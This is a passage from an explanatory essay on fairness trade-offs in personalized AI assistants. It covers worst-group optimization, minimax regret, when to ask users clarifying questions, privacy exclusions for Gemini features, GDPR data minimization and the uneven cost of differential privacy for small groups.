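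Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that a pure worst-group rule may be too cautious. They suggest minimizing a mix of the average loss and the worst group's loss, but leave open how to set the proportions. In the two-person briefing, putting 15 percent of the weight on the worst-off person's loss is enough to move x all the way to 0.54.

If the assistant chooses separately for A and B, maximin doesn't change its choices. B is still worse off, but −0.4 is already the best setting for B on the evidence, and giving A a worse answer wouldn't help B. Group Robust Preference Optimization can change the answers, even though its prompts name the user's group, because all the groups share one model and extra weight on one group changes what that model learns. The estimates for A and B are separate, so putting more weight on B would not change either of them.

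### When the worst-served group is only the noisiest

B's expected loss is high partly because no briefing can reduce it below 0.8. *Minimax regret* leaves out such unavoidable losses. A person's regret is their loss minus the lowest loss that any available option would give them, and the rule picks the option that makes the largest regret as small as possible. Here, A's regret is their expected loss minus 0.1, and B's is theirs minus 0.8. The answer is then 0.7, the same as with equal weights, so maximin's whole shift toward B comes from B's unavoidable uncertainty.

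Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example of how this can go badly wrong. The correct answer is always 0.1 for the first group, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability for the second. The system must answer either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

| Answer | Loss, first group | Loss, second group | Regret, first group | Regret, second group |
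|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Minimizing the worst loss gives 0.6. This improves the second group's result by 0.03, worsens the first group's by 0.21, and leaves the second group with a high loss that comes almost entirely from randomness. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) makes the general point that one noisy group can dominate the calculation and cause the method to neglect the others.

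The same thing can happen with people's choices between answers. In the earlier example of shifting weights, the losses of 0.69 and 0.33 could belong to a model that already fits both groups perfectly. The lowest possible loss is 0.33 for people who pick the same kind of answer 90 percent of the time, and 0.69 for people who choose at random, perhaps because they are rushing through a paid task. The method would keep shifting weight to the random group, although the model has nothing more to learn from it. Robust training without group labels has the same weakness.

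Some later methods use regret for this reason. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes MinMax-DPO, which infers hidden groups from people's choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, but minimizes the largest regret of any group. Regret isn't always the better measure, though. In another example from Agarwal and Zhang, one option causes losses of 0.5 and 0.9 to two groups, while a second causes losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The second seems clearly better overall, and minimizing the worst loss picks it. Minimax regret picks the first because of a third option, which would cause losses of 0 and 1. Since the first group could have had no loss, its regret equals its full loss, which is slightly smaller under the first option than the second.

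Researchers also disagree about how to interpret noise in a group's data. In federated learning, several organizations train one model without pooling their data. Carey and Wu (2025), in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, use the noise in an organization's data to judge how disadvantaged it is. In one of their scenarios, a hospital can't afford good MRI equipment, so its images are worse. Helping that hospital seems fair, and subtracting its noise could hide the disadvantage. But giving its data extra weight in training can't sharpen the images, so the hospital may gain much more from a new scanner.

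A developer may not know which group is worst served. Suppose a reward model is right 70 percent of the time for each of ten groups, and the developer tests it on 25 comparisons from each. The lowest of the ten measured accuracies will average about 56 percent by chance, and the developer would give extra weight to a group that is served no worse than the others. Shrinking each group's result toward the overall average would reduce these false alarms, but it would also hide a small group that is badly served.

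### Different answers for different groups

These trade-offs shrink if the model can give groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method that does this for overlapping groups, such as women and people who work from home, and needs only one comparison per person. The method keeps a separate set of answer probabilities for each group, and answers each user from a weighted mixture of the sets for all their groups. Each person's comparison updates the sets for every group they belong to.

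The method aims to do nearly as well for each group as the best fixed set of probabilities for that group. This is closer to minimax regret than to maximin, because it doesn't sacrifice one group to help another that is bound to do badly. The error bound is still larger for groups with less data. Its main term is ten times as large for a group that makes up 1 percent of users as for a group containing everyone.

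Brodkey and colleagues tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They measured *distortion*, the benefit a group would get from its own best fixed probabilities of being served each coffee, divided by the benefit it actually got. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with a leading method that is trained for the whole population and serves everyone alike. That group's ideal would therefore have given it 8 percent more benefit than their method did and 28 percent more than the leading method did. Serving a coffee at random scored 1.12, better than the leading method, which raised average benefit but lowered it for several groups.

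In a second test, a language model played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?". The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with the new method, 1.36 with the population-wide method, and 1.74 when answers were chosen at random. Two of the six answers were factually wrong, and choosing at random is a safe way to treat groups equally only when none of the answers is bad.

The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, and gave the method each person's group memberships. A real assistant may lack this information about a new user, and the relevant groups may have no names. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists sampling, uncertainty and combining preferences among the field's persistent problems.

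### Caution about what one person wants

The discussion so far has applied maximin across people or groups. An assistant can also apply it to one person, by imagining everything the person might want and choosing the answer whose worst outcome would be least bad. This can have the opposite effect on a user the assistant knows little about.

Suppose B, who is one of two types, asks an assistant for help. The assistant assigns a 70 percent probability to B being the first type. It can tailor its answer to either type or give a generic answer that is moderately useful to both.

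| Answer | Benefit if B is the first type | Benefit if B is the second type | Expected benefit | Lowest benefit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1, for the first type | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Option 2, for the second type | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Generic | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Option 1 maximizes expected benefit. The generic answer is the maximin choice because it is never worth less than 4, and it is also the minimax regret choice because it never falls short of the ideal by more than 6. Choosing the generic answer spares B a 30 percent chance of getting nothing useful, but lowers expected benefit by 3 units.

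This loss falls mainly on people the assistant doesn't know. Suppose it is 98 percent sure that A is the first type and ignores any possibility below 5 percent. A gets option 1, with an expected benefit of 9.8. B gets 7 if the assistant maximizes expected benefit but only 4 if it is cautious, so caution widens the gap between A and B from 2.8 to 5.8. The caution is meant to protect people like B from bad mistakes, but it gives them blander service and leaves them further behind.

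Ignorance alone doesn't justify the generic answer. Even if the two types were equally likely, either tailored option would have an expected benefit of 5. Choosing between the two by coin toss would give each type that same expected benefit, which beats the generic answer under both cautious rules if they judge options by expected benefit. But a coin toss would still leave half of users with nothing useful, so it doesn't help someone who wants protection from that outcome.

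The two kinds of caution can also lead to the same choice. If 100 people send the same first message as B, option 1 gives about 70 of them a benefit of 10 and the other 30 nothing, while the generic answer gives everyone 4. If the 30 share a dialect or a disability, caution about each individual also protects a group the developer may not have known existed.

On a sliding scale, being cautious about one person may not change the choice of setting. B's possible ideal levels of detail are spread evenly around −0.4, so that setting has the lowest expected loss and is also the safest choice for any range of possibilities centered on it.

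Developers can build similar caution into training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes a method that splits the comparisons into equal parts, trains a deliberately pessimistic model on each, and combines the models pessimistically. This guards against answers that look good only because of errors in the data, but the developer still doesn't learn what any particular user wants.

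Caution makes most sense when a wrong guess does serious harm, and the benefits in the table can include that harm. If option 1 would injure someone of the second type, its benefit to them might be −20 instead of 0. Its expected benefit would then be 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1. The generic answer would have a higher expected benefit, so no special rule would be needed to choose it. A careful generic answer may be the best service B can get on a question about mixing medicines, but B would probably rather take the chance on a question about what to cook tonight.

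## Asking users instead of guessing

Instead of choosing cautiously on B's behalf, an assistant can ask what B wants, although B then has to spend time answering.

### The value of one more question

In the original two-person example, an answer is as informative as any other signal. Asking B one more question would lower B's expected loss by 0.133, while asking A would lower A's by only 0.0024, so an assistant that gives both people equal weight would ask B.

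This can change if the assistant has trouble interpreting B's signals. Suppose their noise variance is 40 instead of 4, perhaps because of a language problem, and A is a fairly new user with 4 signals.

| | Expected loss now | Expected loss after one more question | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (4 signals, noise variance 4) | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.056 |
| B (1 signal, noise variance 40) | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.023 |

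If the assistant weights A's and B's losses equally, it should now ask A first, although B's expected loss is almost twice as high. To ask B first, it would have to count B's losses about 2.4 times as much as A's.

Letting the assistant ask more questions would leave B worse off relative to A. The assistant would ask A five questions before asking B any, then divide the rest so that B's expected loss stayed at about 3.2 times A's, however many it asked. This is a small example of the result Ding and colleagues proved about limited feedback budgets.

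A better question could help B without any change in the weights. If asking in B's own language reduced the noise variance of the answer to 4, the question would lower B's expected loss by 0.19, more than three times A's gain.

### Dividing a budget of tests between two groups

*Strategic Attribute Learning* (Benkert, Matysková and Starkov, 2025) gives a more general model of this choice. A researcher divides a fixed number of tests among several unknown quantities, and a decision-maker then acts on the results. If both want the same thing, the researcher first tests the quantity with the highest product of importance and uncertainty. Once testing either of two quantities would be equally valuable, the researcher splits the remaining tests in proportion to their importance.

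Equal weights therefore lead to equal uncertainty if tests are equally informative about everyone and the budget is large enough. In the original example, the assistant would ask B its next 35 questions and then divide any further questions evenly between A and B.

Benkert and colleagues also consider a politician who sets one policy for two groups but favors group 1. Nobody knows either group's ideal policy, and both are equally uncertain. The politician can choose the tests or leave that choice to an adviser. The table applies their formulas to a politician who gives 60 percent of the weight to group 1 and 40 percent to group 2. The variance of each group's ideal is 1, and the whole budget would buy one test with a noise variance of 1.

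| Who chooses the tests | Share of tests, group 1 | Share of tests, group 2 | Expected loss, group 1 | Expected loss, group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The politician | 80% | 20% | 0.653 | 1.053 | 1.707 |
| An impartial adviser | 50% | 50% | 0.773 | 0.907 | 1.680 |
| An adviser who favors group 2 just enough for equality | 35% | 65% | 0.843 | 0.843 | 1.686 |

The impartial adviser narrows the gap a lot and produces the lowest total loss, even though the politician still makes the decision. Fully closing the gap wastes some information, because the politician makes less use of what the tests reveal about group 2, though the waste is tiny in this example.

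A company could similarly use one rule to choose an assistant's questions and another to choose its answers. If the answers favored some users, the assistant could ask the others more questions. But the model assumes that tests are equally informative about both groups, and that assumption failed when the assistant read B poorly.

### When asking lowers the average

The calculations so far limit the number of questions but leave out the burden of answering them. Park and colleagues include that burden in their model of two clusters of users with opposite tastes, in which individuals sometimes depart from their cluster's pattern. The assistant has to decide several yes-or-no features, such as whether a trip should include a particular museum. A user's benefit is the number of features the assistant gets right minus the number of questions the user answers.

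When a user answers a question about one feature, the assistant is sure to get that feature right, but the burden of asking cancels out the gain. A question is therefore worthwhile only if the answer also helps the assistant guess the other features. It can because tastes are correlated, so someone who wants one museum probably wants others.

If every user fits their cluster's pattern exactly, one question reveals everything they want. But asking it reduces every user's benefit by 1 unit, including the majority, whom the assistant would have served perfectly without it. The question raises the average benefit only if the minority's share of users is more than 1 divided by the number of features. With six features and a minority of 10 percent, an assistant that maximizes average benefit would never ask it.

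An answer is less informative when people sometimes depart from their group's pattern. Suppose there are ten features, 90 percent of users belong to the majority, and each person departs from their group's pattern on 10 percent of features. If the assistant asks nothing and guesses the majority's tastes, majority users get 9 units on average and minority users get 1. If it asks one question and then guesses the tastes of the group that the answer matches, both groups get 7.4 on average. Each minority user gains 6.4 units and each majority user loses 1.6, but there are nine times as many majority users. The overall average therefore falls from 8.2 to 7.4, so the assistant doesn't ask.

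Asking questions helps more when the clusters are the same size. With the same ten features, one question then raises everyone's expected benefit from 5 to 7.4. With 30 features, it is sometimes best to ask two questions, especially when the assistant has a fairly good but uncertain idea of the user's cluster. If people's tastes are close to random, asking is pointless whatever the cluster sizes, because one answer reveals almost nothing about the other features.

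These results depend heavily on how much of a burden each question is to the user. In the example with the 10 percent minority, asking two questions would raise the average if the burden of each were equivalent to losing less than about 0.4 of a correct feature. A quick tap on one of two options might well be less of a burden than that.

### Inequality aversion and hedged answers

Park and colleagues then give extra importance to people who do badly. They use a common formula from economics:

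W = average of U^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here U is a person's benefit, and γ measures aversion to inequality. When γ is 0, W is the ordinary average. As γ rises, low benefits count more heavily, and in the limit the rule becomes maximin. Suppose one option gives two people 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The first has the higher average, but when γ is 2 the second has the higher W (−0.25 compared with −0.56).

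Aversion to inequality changes the assistant's guesses as well as the number of questions it asks. An inequality-averse assistant may mix the tastes of two clusters instead of filling every gap with those of the likelier one. Suppose there are 40 features and two equally large clusters, and a user answers 20 questions, 12 in line with one cluster and 8 with the other. An assistant that maximizes the average would base all 20 remaining guesses on the first cluster. An assistant with the highest levels of aversion would split its guesses 12 to 8, so a traveler might get a plan with both museums and restaurants.

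A moderate increase in γ can make it worth asking more questions, because the answers reduce the risk of assigning someone to the wrong cluster and getting nearly everything wrong. But answering questions also reduces the user's benefit. If the assistant asks about every feature, it makes no mistakes, but everyone's benefit is exactly zero. In the simulations with 10 and 25 features and a 10 percent chance of departure, the best number of questions first rose with γ and eventually fell back to none.

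The fall to zero occurs because the rule depends on the worst possible result. A person gets nothing when every guess is wrong, and this is more likely with fewer guesses. With ten features, equal clusters and half the guesses from each, the chance of getting nothing is about 6 in a million with no questions and 12 in a million with one. Extreme inequality aversion favors not asking because of this difference, but the difference is a weak reason for a real assistant not to ask. The reason disappears when questions burden users so little that answering all of them still leaves everyone better off than the worst guess would.

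### The sushi experiment

Park and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They treated each person's top two as likes and the other eight as dislikes. A decision tree chose the most informative questions, and the system filled in the remaining answers with the most likely values. Each question lowered the score by 0.3 of what a correct answer added.

| Inequality aversion (γ) | Best number of questions |
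|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 4 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 |

Asking four questions gave the highest average benefit, but people with common tastes gained most. Asking ten produced near-perfect equality but a lower average benefit. Equality did not fall later because, with the number of points deducted per question here, everyone still had 7 points left after answering all ten.

The top figure depends on how the system filled the gaps. Everyone in the data has exactly two likes, so an assistant that asked nothing and guessed "dislike" ten times would be wrong twice for everybody. Each person would get 8 points, which is better than 7 for any value of γ. That assistant would score well despite being useless for ordering lunch, because identifying a dislike earns as much credit as identifying a favorite. The experiment supports the general claim that inequality aversion can justify more questions,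 but its specific numbers are weak evidence of how many a real assistant should ask.

### Who bears the burden of answering

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats every question as equally burdensome for every user, although the burden varies with people's circumstances and with how specific the question is. The people an assistant has most reason to ask may also find its questions hardest to answer. Someone typing in a second language will probably take longer than a fluent user, and someone new to a subject may not understand the options.

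Suppose the effort of answering a question adds 0.05 to a user's loss in the original two-person example. An equal-weights assistant would ask B four questions and A none. It wouldn't ask B a fifth because that would reduce B's expected loss by only 0.044. Four questions would reduce B's expected loss to 0.44, or 0.64 with the effort included. B would be better off than with no questions, but would have done work that A didn't have to do.

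If each answer adds 0.1 to B's total, only one question is worth asking, and the total is 0.77. The assistant might not know how much an answer adds. If it assumes 0.05 when the real figure is 0.15, it still asks four questions and B's total is 1.04, which is worse than the 0.8 from asking nothing. Making questions optional would help, as long as B can tell in advance which ones are worth answering.

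Spreading the burden evenly wouldn't necessarily be better. Asking A four questions as well would add 0.2 to A's burden and improve A's service by less than 0.01. Persistent memory is a better way to reduce the burden, because B would answer once and benefit in later conversations. B would gain very little from answering, though, if B left after a day.

Choosing questions well also reduces the burden on users. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. After each answer, the method updates its estimate of the whole profile and chooses the next question. Its profiles matched users' true preferences 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent for a system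 trained by reinforcement learning, and it needed 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer interactions. This reduction depends on preferences being correlated, so it should be smallest for people with unusual combinations of preferences.

### How often assistants ask useful questions

Older models almost never asked users to clarify ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60 to 80 percent of the time. But when they had to answer the questions, they asked for clarification in at most about 5 percent of ambiguous cases. The recognition figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, since many models also called clear questions ambiguous.

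Newer models are more likely to ask users for missing information. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) scored 25 models on 500 simulated requests that lacked crucial information. The average was 24.2 percent, and 12 older models scored under 10 percent. The newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62.2 and 81.4 percent. The scores reflect the quality of the questions as well as their frequency, because a model lost 4 points out of 10 if it didn't ask about the most important missing information. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that people don't always want a model to ask, since an experienced user may leave a request vague on purpose and prefer an immediate answer.

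Asking more often doesn't guarantee better questions. In *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38 percent of the trials in which it asked anything. Google's Gemini models asked for too little in 31 percent of theirs. Across all models, that rate was 26 percent overall and 48 percent among failed tasks.

Simply telling a model to ask may not fix this. In the experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), prompted models either asked about every request or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. The researchers instead trained a model with two rewards. One depended on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, which resembles the value of a question in the two-person model. The other was positive when the model asked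 about an ambiguous request and negative when it asked about a clear one.

Most of these tests use requests that have a correct interpretation and simulated users who always know the answer, but real users may not know it. *When and What to Ask* (2026) notes that non-experts, such as patients describing symptoms, often leave out key details. A patient who doesn't realize that a detail matters needs the assistant to ask about it, but may also struggle to answer reliably.

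### What answers improve

AI agents use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, so a wrong guess can do more damage than a bland reply. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks and removed the goal, the background information or the rules the agent had to follow, or made them vague. It tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in 20,160 runs with four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context).

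When the goal was unclear, agents completed the task 57 percentage points less often than with full instructions. When the rules were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but compliance with the rules fell by 73. Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated the benefit of replies from runs in which the same system had full instructions. By that estimate, replies would mainly have helped agents finish tasks and would have prevented few rule violations. Agents seem to ask when they are stuck, but not when they can finish the job in a way the user would have forbidden. How often an agent asked also varied more with the harness than with the model, so two people using the same model can get quite different chances to explain what they want.

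The best evidence about people's reactions comes from an experiment in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), in which 180 participants each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation, and the other half went straight to the recommendation. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a requirement stated in the task.

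| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that led to a request for a different option based on preference | 19% | 11% |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People in the study who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They rated the effort of answering at only 2.8 out of 7, but all participants spoke English as a first language and most used AI daily or weekly. The study therefore provides little evidence about the burden on people who find answering hard.

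The fall in preference requests probably overstates the benefit for people with common tastes. When the study's assistant didn't ask questions, it picked between the two preference options at random. A real assistant would guess the more popular one, which would already suit most people. People with less common tastes would still gain from being asked.

The harm came from errors the questions didn't address. In one task, a participant might say they wanted to install a smart lock themselves. The assistant would then recommend a lock they could install, but it would take two weeks to arrive and the task required installation within one. Participants accepted 60 percent of recommendations with an error in a part of the decision they had answered a question about, compared with 43 percent when the error was in another part. They may have taken the assistant's attention to their preference as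 a sign that it had checked everything else.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system should run extra checks on the parts of an answer it has asked the user about. This would suit someone like B, who has already spent time answering questions and may be less able to spot a mistake in the result.

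## Privacy choices and the quality of service they cost

Personal Intelligence lets Gemini draw on a person's Gmail, photos and other Google data. Some people use Gemini without it because they would rather get a worse answer than tell an assistant what it needs to know. Others would happily share their data, but Google doesn't let them.

### Three ways to miss out on Personal Intelligence

On September 2, 2026, Google's *Personal Intelligence* page described a worldwide rollout that excluded the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria. Google also excluded people under 18 and anyone using a business or school account.

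The European exclusions date from at least April, when Google extended the feature to most of the world, according to Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet*. In October, Business Today's *Google Gemini in Android Auto can now use your Gmail and Photos* reported the same four exclusions for Gemini in cars. Later that month the feature was still unavailable in the EEA, with no start date, according to the German article *Googles Datenschutzerklärung und Werbung*. In December, *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) reported that a different feature, Gemini Tasks, was reaching 184 more markets but not Europe, although Google said it was working on bringing it there.

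Google's page gives no reason for the exclusions. The Next Web's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026) noted that Google also hadn't explained why Gemini Tasks (originally called Gemini Spark) was unavailable in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. Chip.pl's *Przeczyta maila, sprawdzi bilet i znajdzie drogę ze zdjęcia* (2026) suggests that EU privacy law and the Digital Markets Act are probably responsible, but this is a journalist's guess. The Act doesn't apply in Switzerland, the UK or Nigeria, so it can't be the whole explanation.

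Suppose three people ask Gemini to plan a vacation. The first lives in Madrid and would gladly connect her 15 years of Gmail, but Google doesn't offer that feature in Spain. The second lives in Chicago, has just as much Gmail, and leaves the feature off. The third also lives in Chicago but opened his first Google account last week. They all get the same general plan, but for different reasons. Google could improve the first person's plan by offering the feature in Spain. It should respect the second person's decision. Connecting Gmail wouldn't help the third person, who has almost no history, so he needs Gemini to ask good questions or start from a good default.

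Google stores the first two users' email whether or not Gemini can use it, so they differ from other users only in Gemini's access to it. The woman in Madrid therefore bears the privacy risk of a long Google history without getting this benefit from it.

### What the GDPR requires of a personalized assistant

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 5 includes *data minimization*, the principle that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, point out that "adequate" can mean more data, especially when a system would otherwise be inaccurate for an underrepresented group. They add that an aim such as "improving user experience" is generally too vague to count as a purpose, so it is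 unclear whether personalization does.

Data minimization covers the type and detail of data as well as the amount. *Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022) explains that it also applies to giving others access to data. An assistant planning a trip might therefore read the free dates in someone's calendar but not their medical appointments.

People need different amounts of data, so it is hard to say how much is necessary. In the assistant example, limiting everyone to four signals would leave most people with an expected loss of 0.5, but someone whose messages are four times as noisy would have an expected loss of 0.8.

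Article 7 of the GDPR sets conditions for consent, which is one of several legal grounds for using personal data. A company must be able to show that the person agreed, and must make it as easy to withdraw consent as to give it. Consent is less likely to count as freely given if the company requires data it doesn't need to provide the service. If someone withdraws consent by disconnecting their Gmail, a profile that Gemini has already built may still contain conclusions from old emails. Google can't easily remove these unless it has recorded where each one came from.

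Article 20 gives people a right to *data portability*, which lets them obtain, in a machine-readable format, the personal data they have provided to a company and pass it to another. The right applies only if the first company processes the data automatically and on the basis of consent or a contract. EU regulators count records of a person's activity as data the person has provided, but not the conclusions a company draws from those records.

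A could therefore take 36 messages to a rival assistant but might have to leave behind the estimate of +1.8. This doesn't matter much if the rival interprets the messages equally well, because it can recalculate the estimate. The estimate alone would be less useful, because it could come from 36 signals averaging +2 or from a single signal of +9, and how much weight the rival should give it depends on which.

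### Film recommendations from fewer ratings

Biega and colleagues tested how much worse recommendations get when a system has less of a person's history. They used about 2,500 MovieLens users with at least 45 ratings each. The recommender had the full histories of 70 percent of them, but only a few ratings from each of the others. The table shows the results when the researchers picked those few ratings at random. Error is the root-mean-square error in stars, for ratings that range from 0.5 to 5.

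| Ratings used per person | Share of ratings withheld | Error, nearest neighbors | Error, matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| All available | n/a | 0.915 | 0.818 |

Withholding 99 percent of a person's ratings raised the average error by only 7 percent with matrix factorization, but by 16 percent with the nearest-neighbor method, which relies on finding people with similar ratings.

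These losses look small partly because film ratings don't vary much. Ratings of 3, 3.5 and 4 stars made up 61 percent of the total, so even a crude guess is rarely far off. With matrix factorization, the order of each person's top ten films was no worse using one of their ratings than using all of them, so the longer histories apparently added very little to that ranking.

Some individuals also had large losses that the average doesn't show. With nearest neighbors, results varied most among people with shorter histories and people whose tastes resembled few others'. Losses tended to be larger for people who had the lowest errors with full data. Biega and colleagues call these users underserved, although a low error means the system had been serving them well. Some of this pattern could be chance, because each person had only about 20 test ratings. Some people had low errors by luck and would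 probably have had higher errors in any second test.

Biega and colleagues define data minimization in two ways. Global minimization collects the fewest ratings that keep average quality close to what full data would achieve. Per-user minimization collects the fewest that keep quality that close for every individual. Under either definition, the company collects the same number of ratings from each person, so per-user minimization makes it collect as many from everyone as it needs for the person who is hardest to serve.

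The assistant example shows why the average is a poor guide. Cutting the number of signals from 36 to 4 raises the loss from 0.09 to 0.25 for someone with exactly average needs, and from 0.13 to 1.25 for someone whose ideal setting is 2.

Which data people share also matters. When matrix factorization used only a person's favorite films, its error rose from 0.886 with one favorite to 0.999 with 15. The extra favorites made its predictions worse because it treated them as typical of everything the person watches. An assistant could make the same mistake with people who share only their flattering or harmless data.

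### Who has most reason to withhold

Someone may have good reason to hide their sexuality in a country that criminalizes it, or their address from a violent former partner. Someone without legal immigration status may not want a company to have a record of where they live and work.

Withholding personal information worsens service most for people with unusual needs, and sometimes the fact that makes their needs unusual is also dangerous to reveal. For example, some heartburn medicines interfere with some HIV drugs. If someone hides from an assistant that they take one of these drugs, they might get heartburn advice that would be fine for almost anyone else but harmful to them. But a fact can also be dangerous to reveal and irrelevant to the request. Someone hiding from a former partner can keep their address secret and still get excellent recipes.

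Withholding information can itself reveal something about a person. Suppose 10 percent of users have a stigmatized illness, and half of them turn off an assistant's memory, while only 5 percent of other users do. A user who has turned memory off then has a 53 percent chance of having the illness, compared with 10 percent if both groups turned it off at the same rate. People with nothing to hide can therefore protect others by turning memory off too.

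But people who share their data can also help those who don't. The recommender in the film experiment did well with a single rating from a person partly because it had the full histories of many others. An assistant can likewise use what it learns from people who share to set better defaults for people who don't, as long as the two groups want similar things.

Suppose they don't, and the people who withhold have ideal settings that average 1 while everyone else's average 0. A default of 0 gives the withholders an expected loss of 2. If 50 of them each contribute one anonymous signal and the assistant uses the average as the default for the whole group, the expected loss falls to 1.1. If the volunteers are closer to everyone else, with ideals that average 0.5, it falls only to 1.35. A few volunteers can therefore help thousands of people who share nothing, but the same statistics would make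 it easier to guess what those people are hiding.

### What differential privacy costs small groups

The 50 volunteers may want protection too. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's data can affect what a system produces. Let M be a procedure that uses random noise, such as a way of training a model, and let d and d′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

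Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance, often one in a million. When ε is 0.1, one record can make a result at most about 11 percent more likely, apart from that allowance. When ε is 2, it can make the result up to 7.4 times as likely. A smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise.

The noise affects small groups most. Suppose the company adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 to the total of the volunteers' signals before calculating the average. With 50 volunteers, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.4, which raises the group's expected loss from 1.1 to 1.26. With 5,000 volunteers, the standard deviation is only 0.004, and the noise has almost no effect on the expected loss.

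Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found a similar effect in neural networks. In ordinary training, each example produces a correction to the model. Differentially private training caps the size of each correction and adds noise to the sum. A rare group's examples tend to need larger corrections, so the cap shrinks them more, and the group has fewer examples to outweigh the noise.

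In the clearest test, the model learned to read handwritten digits from about 6,000 examples of most digits but only 500 of 8. Ordinary training was 97 percent accurate on the 8s and 99 percent accurate on the 2s. With differential privacy at an ε of 6.23, accuracy fell to 77 percent on the 8s but only to 98 percent on the 2s. The cap or the noise alone reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93 percent, so most of the damage came from combining them.

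Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern with faces as with digits. They trained a model to classify gender from 29,500 photos of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, and private training reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces. In a separate test, private training also reduced accuracy more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in Standard American English. That test is less convincing because, to speed up training, the researchers had marked most of the tweets with an emoji that revealed both the dialect and the correct answer.

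Group size only partly explains which groups a private model serves worse. In a test on wildlife photos, the private model did well on reptiles even though they were fairly rare in the data. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit posts, the private version did worse than the ordinary one for people with moderately large vocabularies. It did better for people with very small vocabularies, because it tended to predict the most common words and these people used few others.

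Later studies of language models have found that differential privacy lowers the quality of their output, but they don't settle whether most of the loss falls on small groups. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, tuned five language models under different levels of privacy. With stronger privacy, the models' texts were at least 77 percent shorter and at least 9 percent less grammatical. These results aren't broken down by group.

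Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, tested VaultGemma, a small Google model trained with differential privacy from the start. In one test of stereotypes about gender and occupation, it preferred the stereotypical sentence 50 percent of the time, as an unbiased model would, while two ordinary Gemma models preferred it 59 and 62 percent of the time. The improvement didn't carry over consistently to other kinds of tests. Most of the tests that could have compared accuracy between groups were uninformative, because all three models did little better than guessing.

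Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that 43 percent of the claims in articles about AI written by VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, were correct, compared with 52 percent for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. They also trained GPT-2, a much older model, on invented facts. Without differential privacy, it learned facts that appeared only once in each of 15 passes through the data. With differential privacy at an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. Facts that matter mainly to a small group, such as details of a local festival, are often rare in training data, so that group could lose more than others, though the study didn't test this.

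Differential privacy protects the people whose data trains a model by limiting how much the model's output depends on any one person's data. It can't make an assistant's memory of one user private in the same way, because personalized answers have to depend on that user's data.

### Knowing more while exposing less

Four other remedies could help the person who takes an HIV drug and wants safe advice about heartburn.

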